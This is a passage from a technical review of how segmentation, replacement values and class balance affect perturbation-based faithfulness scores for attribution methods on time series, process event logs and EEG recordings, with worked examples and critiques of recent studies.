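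**NNSegment** is the segmentation method in LIMESegment, a version of LIME for time series. It cuts the series into small windows, finds the most similar window for each, and marks a change point where adjacent windows have different matches.

**Merging** works in the opposite direction, starting with too many segments. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce a method of this kind in *InteDisUX*, and theirs also uses the model:

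1. Cut the series into small equal segments and calculate each one's attribution by integrated gradients.
2. Try merging each pair of neighbours.
3. Calculate how much each merger increases the average difference between consecutive segments.
4. Calculate how much it increases a faithfulness score, which is the drop in the model's output when the most important segment is reversed in time.
5. Among the mergers that lower neither quantity, choose the one that increases the difference between segments most. Repeat until none is left.

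With automatic segmentation, the number of segments can vary from one series to the next. It varied for pedestrian counts in a city, which depend on the day's events, but hardly at all for outlines of hands.

Tran and colleagues tested InteDisUX on 12 datasets with five types of neural network. It had a higher faithfulness score than LIMESegment on all 12, by up to 0.487. However, InteDisUX also uses this score to guide its mergers, so it is evaluated on the measure it optimises. Their comparisons suggest that this matters a lot. With integrated gradients as the attribution method throughout, segments merged without the faithfulness score beat LIMESegment's on only 6 of the 12 datasets, the number expected by chance. Adding the score to the mergers then improved the result on all 12.

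The score also ignores the size of the reversed segment. LIMESegment always produces three segments, so its most important one may cover a large part of the series. This could help explain why LIMESegment had higher faithfulness on most datasets than two older methods with equal windows. With only three segments, LIMESegment's replacement rule can produce just 2³ = 8 different altered versions of a series, which is very little data for fitting LIME's formula.

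Some methods do not rely on a single division of the series into windows. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* (Meng, Wagner and Triguero, 2023) starts with long segments and looks for the smallest set whose replacement changes the predicted class. It then splits those segments and repeats the search, down to single points. This locates evidence precisely without testing every point from the start, but the search never returns to a segment it rejected early on. *ShapeX* (2025) cuts a series where it matches shapelets, short characteristic patterns learned from the training data.

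*Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives* (Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio, 2024) uses rises, falls, peaks and troughs as explanation units. "A steep rise near the start" is easier to understand than "points 12 to 31". But a perturbation metric can't simply remove a rise, because whatever replaces it must still go from the lower level before it to the higher level after it.

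### Eight segmenters on five datasets

With so many algorithms available, the obvious test is to run them on the same data. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. They compared equal windows, ClaSP, NNSegment and five other algorithms, most of which look for changes in the signal's statistics, on these datasets:

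| Dataset | Signal | Channels | Time points | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpoint | Position of a simulated gun as an actor draws it or points | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| UWAVE | Acceleration of a hand making gestures | 3 | 315 | 8 |
| EOG | Voltages around the eye as it moves | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
| Kepler light curves | Brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |
| Military Press | Height of elbows, wrists, shoulders and hips during an exercise | 8 | 161 | 4 |

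Four classifiers were trained on each dataset: ResNet (a neural network), MiniRocket (which applies many small filters and then a linear formula), QUANT (which summarises fixed intervals of the series) and a random forest of decision trees. Each segment's attribution was its Shapley value. SHAP filled in absent segments with either zeros or the average of the training series. This filler, called the background, is separate from the replacement rule that the metric applies later.

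Two metrics scored the attributions. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) introduced the first, InterpretTime, in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. It ranks the time points with positive attributions and ignores the rest. It then replaces growing shares of them, from 5% to 100%, with random values and calculates the relative drop in the model's output each time:

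relative drop = [ S(x) − S(altered x) ] / S(x)

Here S is the probability of the class that the model first predicted. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a relative drop of 0.75. InterpretTime produces two scores:

- **AUCSE** is the area under the curve of relative drops when the top-ranked points go first. A higher score is better.
- **The F-score** also uses a second set of altered series, in which the bottom-ranked points go instead. It rewards attributions whose top points matter and whose bottom points do not.

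Papadeas and colleagues used an extended version of the test that repeats it with several replacement rules. This version comes from *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024).

The second metric, AUC Difference, is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Deletion replaces 4% of the series at a time with values from the "opposite class", which is the average series of the class given the lowest probability in the original prediction. Insertion starts from that average series, so a random order scores zero on average, as it does for the scanned documents.

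The metrics also treat negative attributions differently. InterpretTime never removes a point with a negative attribution, while AUC Difference ranks points by the absolute value of their attributions. AUC Difference can therefore start by replacing segments that count strongly against the prediction, even though replacing them should raise the output.

For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the segmenter, the background and the replacement rule each made little difference. Papadeas and colleagues recommend equal windows as the default because they usually matched or beat the other algorithms and require almost no computation. ClaSP needed manual adjustment to be included, because its default setting found only one segment.

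They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than how they are found. This is plausible, since the number determines the balance between independence and precision in the autoregressive example. But their published figures compare segmenters, backgrounds and replacement rules, and none shows scores for different numbers of segments, so the evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the evidence that the choice of segmenter rarely matters.

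Papadeas and colleagues also found that most of the segmenters produced segments of similar length, except on the Kepler data, which helps explain the near-ties. If an algorithm places its borders almost where equal windows would, the scores will be almost equal too. The comparison then shows that these algorithms add little on these datasets, but it doesn't show that the position of a border is unimportant.

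Their similarity measure, normalised entropy, is also coarse. By the usual formula, it equals 1 when all segments have the same length and approaches 0 as one segment grows to cover nearly the whole series. Ten segments that alternate between 5 and 15 points still score 0.94, although every second border is half an average segment away from where it would be with equal segments.

QUANT may even give equal windows a slight advantage, because it calculates its features over fixed intervals made by repeatedly halving the series, and equal windows can line up with those intervals.

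### The exceptions

Segmentation made a clear difference for ResNet on the Kepler light curves. Three algorithms (binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian) divided these long series into a mixture of very large and very small segments. With a zero background, they had worse F-scores than the others when the metric replaced points with noise drawn from the whole dataset's distribution. They had better F-scores when the metric used the overall mean instead, especially with the average background. Most of the segmenters differed only slightly in AUC Difference. The Kepler results therefore don't identify a better algorithm, because uneven segments make the comparison depend on the replacement rule.

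The other two exceptions involve the background. For MiniRocket on Gunpoint, the average background did better on AUC Difference and zeros did better on AUCSE. Papadeas and colleagues examined this case with ClaSP segments and found that, with the average background, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly as InterpretTime corrupted the series, then rose again. A metric that assumes damage accumulates can't give a meaningful score for such a curve. On Military Press, the average background again did better on AUC Difference, while the background that did better on InterpretTime depended on the replacement rule.

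Turbé and colleagues add noise to the training data so that the model can handle noisy inputs during the test. Papadeas and colleagues left this step out because it made the classifiers other than neural networks less accurate, and the omission may explain these disagreements. They suspect that InterpretTime is reliable only for neural networks trained with such noise.

Averages over a whole dataset can also hide differences between individual series. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) recommends plotting the distribution of score drops, which shows whether an attribution method works on most series, or works very well on some and badly on others. None of the segmenter comparisons described here includes such a plot.

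### Dividing by length

InterpretTime and AUC Difference both require a value for each time point, but segment-based SHAP gives one for each segment. The simple conversion gives every point the value of its segment. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide that value by the segment's length, so that the points' values add up to the segment's value.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a series of 100 points has one segment of 10 points with a Shapley value of 0.30 and another of 90 points with a value of 0.45:

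| Segment | Value | Per point, undivided | Per point, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 90 points | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

The metric removes the long segment first if the values are left undivided, but the short one first if they are divided. The undivided values also add up to 43.5 over all 100 points, although the two segments together account for only 0.75 of the model's output.

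Which order is better depends on the scoring unit. Assume that effects add up and that each segment's effect is spread evenly over its points. The average drop in output is then:

| Removed in one step | Short segment first | Long segment first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.525 | 0.30 |
| A whole segment | 0.525 | 0.60 |

InterpretTime and AUC Difference remove a fixed number of points, so they should start with the segment that has the most effect per point, and dividing by segment length is the right conversion. Dividing by length would be a mistake in a metric that removes whole segments, because that metric should start with the segment that has the largest total effect.

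In the experiments, dividing by segment length improved the scores in the vast majority of cases. ClaSP, binary segmentation, greedy Gaussian and information gain improved most, and the largest improvements were on EOG and the Kepler data, where segment lengths varied most. Equal windows barely improved, because dividing every value by the same length leaves the ranking unchanged. Skipping the division therefore puts every segmenter except equal windows at a disadvantage.

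### Do the metrics favour equal windows?

Even when each segment's score is divided by its length, scoring by time point probably favours equal windows somewhat, because division spreads the score evenly even if the evidence is concentrated in a few points. Suppose the long segment's entire 0.45 came from a spike of 10 points. Removing those 10 points first would be best, since they have more effect than the entire short segment. But division gives them 0.005 each, the same as the 80 irrelevant points around them, and ranks them behind the short segment. Equal windows can dilute a spike too, but they dilute every spike by the same factor.

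Removing whole segments would avoid the conversion but bring back the problem of unequal size. In the example, the first step would replace 90% of the series.

If point-by-point scoring explains why equal windows succeed, they should win under every metric that scores this way. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) provides a test. Its method first groups variables that depend on each other, then cuts each group's time axis where the distribution of values changes. Each player in the Shapley calculation is one group of variables during one segment, so oil temperature and load, for example, can count as one unit for a few hours.

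To score it, they spread each player's value evenly over its cells (a cell is one variable at one time step), replace the top-ranked cells with mean values, and measure how much the prediction error rises. This is the same conversion as dividing by length. On ETTm1, a dataset about the load on electricity transformers, they compared their segments with the same number of fixed windows. A higher score is better:

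| Variables | Change-point segments | Fixed windows |
|---|---|---|
| In groups | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Separate | 18.15 | 20.79 |

Fixed windows scored better than change-point segments only when each variable was treated separately. Kim and Park conclude that change-point segments are more faithful, but the second row of their results shows the opposite. This may be because several related variables together provide clearer evidence of a real change than one noisy variable does. Scoring by single cells did not guarantee that fixed windows would score better.

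These results come from one dataset and one network, and the differences are not large. In a separate test on the same data, the score ranged from 26.5 to 28.9 as the minimum segment length varied between 4 and 16 time steps. That 2.4-point range is almost as large as the 2.6-point difference between the two kinds of segment in the first row. The change-point algorithm also set the number of fixed windows, which gave them an advantage that ordinary equal windows would lack.

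Kim and Park also compared whole attribution methods on four datasets. SequenceSHAP, which finds its segments in the data, scored higher on all four than WindowSHAP, which uses fixed windows. On ETTm1, for example, SequenceSHAP scored 22.2 and WindowSHAP 17.3. TSHAP, which uses sliding windows, scored higher than SequenceSHAP on ETTm1, at 24.4, but lower on the other three. These methods differ in more than their segment borders, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with matched numbers of segments, but it still makes it hard to argue that equal windows are best in general.

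The most likely explanation for the results of Papadeas and colleagues is therefore that most of their segmenters produced nearly equal windows. The scoring gives equal windows an extra advantage where segment lengths vary, but dividing by length removes much of that advantage. Separating these effects properly would require testing every segmenter over the same range of segment counts, on series in which the decisive pattern is known and varies in length.

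For now, equal windows are a sensible default. They are easy to reproduce, they meet the requirement that segments be comparable in size, and more complicated algorithms have not yet consistently outperformed them. Reporting results for several window lengths would be better still, since there is no special reason to prefer any one length.

### Event logs

Some sequences are already divided into pieces. When a bank handles a loan application, its software records each step by name, such as "submit application", "check documents" or "create offer". This record is an event log, and the history of one application within it is a trace. Each event is a discrete unit, like a word, and groups of events form phases of the process.

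Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, find the phases from how often one step follows another in the whole log. Each transition inside a segment adds −log(p) to a total, where p is the transition's probability, and each border adds a fixed penalty β. The algorithm chooses the partition with the lowest total. A border removes the term for the transition it cuts, so the algorithm cuts wherever −log(p) is greater than β. With β = 2, it cuts at transitions with a probability below about 13.5%. The researchers still have to set β, which they do with a standard statistical criterion, but the borders are now easy to interpret because they mark unusual transitions in the process.

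On simulated loan applications with known phase borders, the algorithm found most of the borders, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.89. On a real log of loan applications, it cut correctly predicted traces of 30 events into about eight segments on average. The explanations are easy to read. Segments with repeated offers pushed the prediction towards cancellation, and the last offer often had the strongest effect.

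Sahatova and colleagues also tested faithfulness by replacing the most important events or segments, up to 40% of each trace, and measuring the relative change in the prediction. In a second test they replaced the unimportant ones, which should change little. These are the results for the real loan applications:

| Predicted outcome | Unit | Change, important part replaced | Change, unimportant part replaced |
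|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | Single events | 0.832 | 0.005 |
| Cancelled | Phases | 0.769 | 0.008 |
| Accepted | Single events | 0.909 | 0.525 |
| Accepted | Phases | 1.278 | 0.233 |

The researchers conclude that single events are slightly more faithful and phases are easier to understand. The figures for predicted cancellations support this conclusion. For predicted acceptances, phases did better on both measures, but the scores varied widely between traces, and the model's output was close to zero, which inflates relative changes.

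A second method, which sets borders by comparing distributions instead of transitions, scored about as well as the phases when the important part was replaced (0.773 for cancellations and 1.352 for acceptances). So borders that match the process make an explanation easier to read but not clearly more faithful. They also depend on the process being regular. In a log of administrative cases from a Dutch municipality, there are 283 different activities and most transitions between them are rare. The algorithm cut each trace in this log into about 13 segments of roughly two events, which is hardly coarser than single events.

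## Time series: replacement values, region size and class

After cutting a series into windows, an evaluator must choose what to replace the values in a window with, usually zero or the mean. These are often the same, because researchers commonly standardise a series to a mean of 0. Neither is neutral, since a stretch of zeros in a heart trace, for example, looks like a heart that has stopped beating.

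A constant can also create a step at each end of the replaced stretch, and a network that has learned to react to steps will respond to those edges as well as to the missing content. Replacing one window of 20 points creates at most two steps, but replacing 20 scattered points can create 40. Replacing the points picked by a scattered attribution may therefore degrade the network's predictions more than replacing those picked by a contiguous one, even if the scattered attribution is less accurate.

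### A flat line and a bump

Suppose every series has ten windows. Class 1 is a flat line at 0, and class 2 is the same line with a bump of height 3 in one window. A network gives class 2 a probability of 0.95 if any value is above 1.5, and otherwise gives class 1 a probability of 0.95. A correct attribution ranks the window with the bump first in a class 2 series. In a class 1 series, it gives all ten windows the same value, because a bump in any of them would have changed the prediction.

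The evaluator replaces five windows, one at a time, and averages the drop in the probability of the original class:

| Series | Filler | Drop, most relevant first | Drop, least relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 (bump) | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Class 1 (flat) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 2 (bump) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 1 (flat) | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Zeroing the bump turns class 2 into class 1, while zeroing any part of class 1 changes nothing. The attribution is therefore correct for both classes but looks unfaithful for class 1. With a filler of 3, the drops for the two classes are swapped. However, the 0.90 for class 1 is not evidence of a faithful attribution, because any order of replacement would produce it.

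The average also depends on the mix of classes. With zeros as the filler, the average drop is 0.45 if half the series are flat and 0.09 if 90% are, even though the network and the attributions stay the same.

### Predictions that change in only one direction

Schlegel and Keim (2023) found something similar with real data. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, they tested seven attribution methods with 16 replacement rules and counted how many series changed class. Two of their datasets, FordA and FordB, contain engine recordings that a network has to classify as normal or faulty.

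With the nine rules that altered single points, six of the seven methods changed the predicted class of between 1,743 and 1,746 of the 3,601 FordA series. On FordB, the count was nearly always 1,777 of 3,636. These counts are close to the size of one class, about 1,754 series in FordA and 1,774 in FordB. The replacement values seem to have pushed almost every series into one class, and series already in that class could not change. Such counts are therefore almost useless for judging which attribution is better.

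Schlegel and Keim suspected that the FordB network had learned to recognise one class and assigned everything else to the other. In a follow-up paper, *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (2023), they found that FordA predictions did change in only one direction. The indicator is a weighted average of four terms: whether the class changed, how far the probabilities moved, how much the attributions changed and how similar the altered series stayed to the original. It leaves out the least relevant points and has no check for out-of-distribution inputs, so it doesn't solve the flat-line problem.

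### Comparing both removal orders

The usual test measures only how fast the output falls when the most relevant parts are removed first. *Perturbation Effect* (Šimić, Sabol and Veas, 2022) showed that this is misleading for time series. An extreme replacement value can make any removal order look good, as black probably did for Quickshift's regions on scanned pages.

Researchers still use perturbation tests on time series. *Signal or noise?* compares 12 attribution methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms, partly by how far AUROC (a measure of classification where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) falls when the input is altered. After 30% of the input was altered, AUROC was about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and 0.92 for GradCAM. AUROC may have fallen further for SmoothGrad because the method found the important parts or because it scattered the changes more widely.

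*A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) also treats a larger drop as a sign of a more faithful explanation, although it compares masking high-ranked regions with masking low-ranked ones too. On one dataset, masking the top-ranked regions lowered AUROC by 63.5%, which leaves less than 0.37 even from a perfect score of 1. If masking only removed evidence, the model should guess and score about 0.5. The much lower score suggests that the masked series looked like the wrong class, as the flattened bump does.

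Šimić and colleagues use both removal orders. Their current version, in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025), has three parts. The first is the Decaying Degradation Score:

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Lᵢ and Mᵢ are the model's outputs at point i of the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, and n is the number of points. Dividing by the largest possible value keeps the score between −1 and 1. Cubing the weights makes early differences count more. With 20 removals, and the untouched series as point 1, the first removal has about six times the weight of the tenth.

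The second part is the Perturbation Effect Size, which measures consistency:

PES = (number of series with DDS > 0 − number with DDS < 0) / number of series

The Consistency-Magnitude-Index combines the average DDS with the PES:

CMI = 2 / (1/|DDS| + 1/|PES|), or 0 if the two have opposite signs

The CMI is a harmonic mean, so a low value for either part lowers it. An extreme replacement value that ruins the prediction wherever it is inserted gets a CMI near zero, because the two curves fall together.

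The flat line still causes problems. With zeros as the filler and equal numbers of each class, the average DDS is 0.45, the PES is 0.5 and the CMI is 0.47, but the CMI calculated separately is 0.95 for class 2 and 0 for class 1. The CMI also uses absolute values, so an attribution method that consistently ranks windows backwards can get a high score. Šimić and colleagues argue that such a method is still useful because its ranking can be reversed, but the user has to check the sign of the DDS to know whether to reverse it.

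### Which filler and which region size?

Šimić and colleagues tested 23 replacement rules on five datasets with five network designs, 12 attribution methods and two region sizes. They judged each rule by the highest CMI that any attribution method achieved with it. These are some of the winners when each region covered 2.5% of the series:

| Dataset | Network | Best replacement rule | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
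| FordA | ResNet | Straight line across the gap | 0.45 |
| FordB | ResNet | Mean of the removed stretch | 0.53 |
| Wafer (anomaly detection) | ResNet | Laplace filter | 0.46 |
| Fetal heart recordings | ResNet | Copy of the preceding window | 0.81 |
| Fetal heart recordings | Inception | Zero or the series mean (tied) | 0.72 |
| Fetal heart recordings | Multilayer perceptron | Half signal, half noise | 0.83 |

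The last three rows use the same data, so the best filler depends on what the network has learned as well as on the signal. Even a realistic filler from a trained generative model may therefore fail to remove what a particular network relies on.

The best replacement values overall were zero, the series mean and the output of a Laplace filter, which measures how sharply the curve bends at each point. Smoothing did about as badly as using values far outside the normal range, probably because smoothing removes noise but leaves the main shape of the signal intact.

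Larger regions usually lowered the scores. The best CMI on FordA was about 0.32 lower with regions of 10% than with regions of 2.5%, but only 0.04 to 0.06 lower on the heart recordings and Wafer. Filling gaps with a cubic curve, however, worked better with large regions.

Šimić and colleagues recommend small regions because they give higher scores, but a higher score doesn't prove that the test is more accurate. On a series of 500 points, a 2.5% region covers about 12 points, few enough that much of what is missing can be inferred from the neighbouring points, as in the autoregressive example. Region size hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods. The main exception was GradCAM, which produces blurry heatmaps. With large regions, it moved from second place to first among methods for convolutional networks.

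Using both orders changed which methods scored well. GradCAM and feature ablation, which alters parts of the series and measures the effect, scored best. Feature ablation has a built-in advantage in these tests, as removing one word at a time does for text. KernelSHAP, a sampling version of Shapley values, did poorly on every network, although Schlegel and Keim had recommended it for changing the most predictions. The studies used different networks, so the removal order may not be the only reason their results differ.

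Since nobody can know the best filler in advance, Šimić and colleagues rank the attribution methods under several fillers and average the ranks, weighting each filler by the square of its highest CMI. In their example, the highest CMI was 0.049 with random noise and 0.451 with the series mean, so the ranks obtained with the mean counted about 84 times as much.

This protects against fillers that fail for every class, but it can favour a filler that works for only one. In the flat-line example, the filler 0 has a CMI of 0.47 and the filler 3 a CMI of 0, so the final ranking would depend entirely on the filler 0 and therefore on class 2.

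### Scores that depend on the class

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested whether this happens with real data. They used four datasets, two networks and five attribution methods, and sampled 300 series from each class. Their degradation score (DS) is the plain average of Lᵢ − Mᵢ. For two classes, they also calculated an adjusted score:

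adjusted score = average DS − α · ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

They set α to 1. With equal numbers in each class, the adjusted score is then simply the score of the worse class, which makes it possible to work out the score of the better one. These are the results for InceptionTime (a convolutional network), feature occlusion and a filler of zero:

| Dataset | Average | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
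| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

On all three datasets, nearly the whole average comes from one class, so the average depends heavily on the mix of classes. About 89% of the Wafer test series belong to one class. With that mix, the average would be about 0.48 if the majority class were the higher-scoring one and 0.07 if it were the lower-scoring one.

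Other filler values didn't help much. Baer and colleagues tested nine constants between −2 and 2, and with this network and attribution method, none raised the worse class's score above 0.002 on FordA or 0.039 on FordB. They suspect the networks had learned to associate certain filler values with a class.

The evidence for one class may also be more spread out. On FordA, Šimić and colleagues found that their networks relied on fewer time points to detect a fault than to recognise a normal engine. Removing a few windows would then have little effect on a normal recording, even with a correct attribution and a good filler. Real recordings can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the correct attribution.

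### Series with known answers

A second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), therefore used synthetic data. Each series had 150 points of random noise, with one pattern (a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend) added at a random place. The pattern in class 1 was either twice as high or twice as long as in class 0. Combining the four patterns with these two class differences gave eight datasets.

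They scored each attribution in two ways. One was the degradation score, with zeros or fresh noise as the filler. The other measured how well the highest attributions matched the known location of the pattern, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), rescaled so that chance scores 0:

rescaled score = (AUC-PR − share of points in the pattern) / (1 − share of points in the pattern)

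The location score was higher for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 on six. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the two scores ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29. Baer and colleagues report that the measures agreed only on the two level-shift datasets. Both scores were fairly low there, probably because the attributions concentrated on the edges of the shift.

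The result changes when the two networks are considered separately. The table shows the degradation scores for class 0 and class 1 on the other six datasets, averaged over the three attribution methods and both fillers. The average location score was higher for class 1 in all 12 cases.

| Pattern and difference | ResNet, class 0 / class 1 | InceptionTime, class 0 / class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse, height | 0.54 / −0.08 | 0.27 / 0.02 |
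| Sine, height | 0.50 / 0.07 | 0.37 / 0.43 |
| Trend, height | 0.43 / −0.04 | 0.14 / 0.41 |
| Pulse, length | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.42 |
| Sine, length | 0.56 / −0.01 | 0.26 / 0.34 |
| Trend, length | 0.17 / −0.08 | 0.16 / 0.14 |

For ResNet, the two measures favour opposite classes on every dataset. For InceptionTime, they agree on four of the six datasets, and one of the two disagreements is nearly a tie. The other is on the dataset with pulses of different heights, which InceptionTime classified with only 72% accuracy. The contradiction therefore applies mostly to ResNet, not to perturbation metrics in general.

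The InceptionTime pattern is the one expected from the flat-line example. Removing part of a long wave makes it look like a short one, while removing part of a short wave only makes it shorter. ResNet shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because it tends to predict class 1 when a series looks unusual. If so, one can't tell from the data alone which class a perturbation metric will favour.

The known locations are also an imperfect reference for scoring attributions. A network may need only part of a pattern, and an attribution that highlights only that part is faithful but gets a low location score. In the length datasets, a long wave differs from a short one only in duration, yet the reference marks every point of the long wave as evidence.

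Baer (2026) presents *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating such series, and also warns about shortcuts. If the generated classes also differ in other ways, the network may use those differences instead of the intended pattern.

Standardisation may have created such a shortcut in the 2025 study. A level shift that covers 60 of the 150 points adds 0.24 to the variance of a series if its height is 1 (class 0) and 0.96 if its height is 2 (class 1). If the background noise has a standard deviation of 1, standardising each series shrinks that to about 0.90 in class 0 and 0.71 in class 1. A network could tell the classes apart by the noise level alone, and an attribution that showed this would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

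### What the recommendations can repair

These studies lead to three main recommendations: remove parts in both orders, use several fillers and report the results for each class. They solve different problems:

| Problem | Both orders | Several fillers | Results by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filler ruins every prediction | Reveals it | Help if one filler is milder | No help |
| The attribution ranks windows backwards | Reveal it | No help | No help |
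| The filler looks like one class | No help | Help if another filler suits that class | Reveal it |
| The average depends on the mix of classes | No help | No help | Repair it |

Using several fillers is the least certain of the three. Zero, the series mean and a straight line across the gap all leave a flat line flat, so agreement between them would prove nothing about class 1. The fillers need to resemble different classes. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) uses constants and random noise, based either on the whole dataset or on the same time step in other series. But it measures the effect on a group of separately trained classifiers, so, like ROAR, it has the drawback of not using the model that needs explaining.

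Testing more fillers also takes more computing. If each region is 2.5% of the series, altering half of the series in each order takes 40 model runs, so five fillers take 200 runs for each series and attribution method.

Baer and colleagues also suggest fillers that push the prediction towards different classes. The "opposite class" filler in the AUC Difference metric does this with the average series of another class. If the bump in class 2 always occurs in the fourth window, copying the class 2 average into a flat series changes the prediction only when the evaluator reaches that window. An attribution that ranks the fourth window first would then score 0.90 for class 1, the same as for class 2.

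This no longer works if the bump is equally likely to occur in any of the ten windows, because the average of class 2 is then a flat line at 0.3, which is too low to change the prediction. But in that case all windows of a flat series matter equally, so there is no correct order against which to score an explanation.

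## EEG: dividing a recording by electrode, time window or frequency

An EEG recording has all the problems of a single time series, and one more, which is that its channels record overlapping content.

### Every electrode records a mixture

An EEG recording can be drawn as an image with a row for each channel and a column for each time point, but no region of that image corresponds to an object. Currents in the brain spread through tissue, skull and scalp (volume conduction), so each source reaches every electrode at different strengths. The electrodes also pick up signals from the eyes, the heart and the muscles of the face and neck.

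Overlapping signals in a recording add up, so a single value can contain contributions from all of them. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, contrast this with photographs, where an object hides whatever is behind it and each pixel shows only one object.

Suppose an eye movement e and a brain rhythm b reach three electrodes:

forehead = 0.9e + 0.2b

crown = 0.4e + 0.5b

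back = 0.1e + 0.9b

Deleting the forehead channel removes the clearest copy of the eye movement but no information, because

forehead ≈ 2.55 · crown − 1.19 · back

A real recording has more sources than electrodes, and each electrode adds some noise, so a missing channel is normally harder to reconstruct. But two routine preprocessing steps create exact dependencies between channels. Šarčević and Frid (2026) use both steps in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, on 19-channel recordings from 70 people with depression and 70 without.

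After two preprocessing steps, some EEG channels can be calculated from the others. Average referencing subtracts the mean of all electrodes at each moment. The channels then add up to zero, so any one missing channel equals minus the sum of the others. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits a recording into estimated sources, and cleaning removes those that look like eye movements or muscle activity. If cleaning removes 5 of 19 sources from a 19-channel recording, at most 14 independent signals remain, and at least 5 channels can be calculated from the rest.

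A network may not make use of these dependencies. But a deleted channel clearly fails the requirement of statistical independence.

### Simulated recordings with known answers

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, tested attribution methods on artificial EEG. They simulated a signal in the brain, used a standard head model to calculate how strongly it reached each of 62 electrodes, and added noise. They trained convolutional networks on three tasks: distinguishing brief responses that differed in timing, sign or location; distinguishing bursts in four frequency ranges; and distinguishing sources in the left half of the brain from those in the right.

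One study scored 12 attribution methods by the share of attribution that fell on the known signal. This didn't work for the left-right task, because the source reached every electrode, so attribution anywhere on the scalp counted as correct. For that task, the study compared the pattern of attribution strengths across the electrodes with the true pattern.

DeepLIFT was the most dependable method overall, closely followed by LRP. GradCAM was among the best at finding the right electrodes but poor at finding the right times. Plain gradients, the most common choice in EEG research at the time, often matched the known signal well. But their maps changed little when the researchers randomised the network's weights or the training labels, so the maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

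Like TextFocus, this test does not remove any of the input. Its answer key has the same weakness as the one for synthetic time series, because a network may need only the clearest copy of the signal. The networks were also small by current standards, and many researchers have since turned to EEG foundation models, which learn from thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings before they are adapted to a task.

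### Removing a channel

A channel is the easiest unit to define. It has a name, every channel in a recording has the same length, and an evaluator can remove one by replacing it with a constant such as its mean. The result looks like a recording with a disconnected electrode. In average-referenced data, the channels add up to zero in every training example, but they no longer do after one is flattened. *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* (2024) lists out-of-distribution inputs among the drawbacks of perturbing EEG.

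In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) tested six attribution methods on five foundation models, using three datasets: Mumtaz2016 (30 healthy people and 34 with depression), TUAB (normal and abnormal hospital recordings) and TUEV (short events of six types, such as epileptic discharges). Each method gives a number to every combination of channel and time patch, and a channel's attribution is the sum of its numbers. They then flattened one channel at a time and recorded how far the output fell. Their score is Spearman's rank correlation between the channels' attributions and these falls.

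For the model CBraMod on Mumtaz2016, integrated gradients reached 0.981 for healthy people and 0.972 for people with depression. These two results are not independent, since the electrodes O1, O2 and T6 were among those that counted most for "healthy" and most against "depressed", as expected from a network that chooses between two classes.

The results on TUAB varied much more:

| Model | Integrated gradients, normal / abnormal | Occlusion, normal / abnormal |
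|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.71 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.99 |
| EEGMamba | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.90 |
| LaBraM | −0.15 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.63 |
| EEGPT | 0.06 / 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.67 |
| BIOT | −0.35 / 0.09 | −0.41 / 0.76 |

Occlusion works by masking, so it has the same built-in advantage here as feature ablation has on other time series. This makes its correlation of −0.41 for BIOT even more surprising. Ma and Wang say their analyses cover whole populations, but the caption for these results names only one person for each class. The correlations may therefore be based on many windows from only two people.

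Channels are not even the same kind of unit for all five models. The rankings for LaBraM and EEGPT list single electrodes, while those for the other three list bipolar channels, each of which is the difference between two electrodes. For abnormal recordings, CBraMod's top five under integrated gradients include F8-T4 and FP2-F8:

F8-T4 = F8 − T4

FP2-F8 = FP2 − F8

Two of the top five channels contain the signal from electrode F8, with opposite signs. Flattening one leaves F8 in the other, so removing channels one at a time can underestimate how much the model relies on that electrode. T3-T5 and T5-O1, also in the top five, share T5 in the same way. An evaluator could treat the electrode as the unit by changing both of its channels together.

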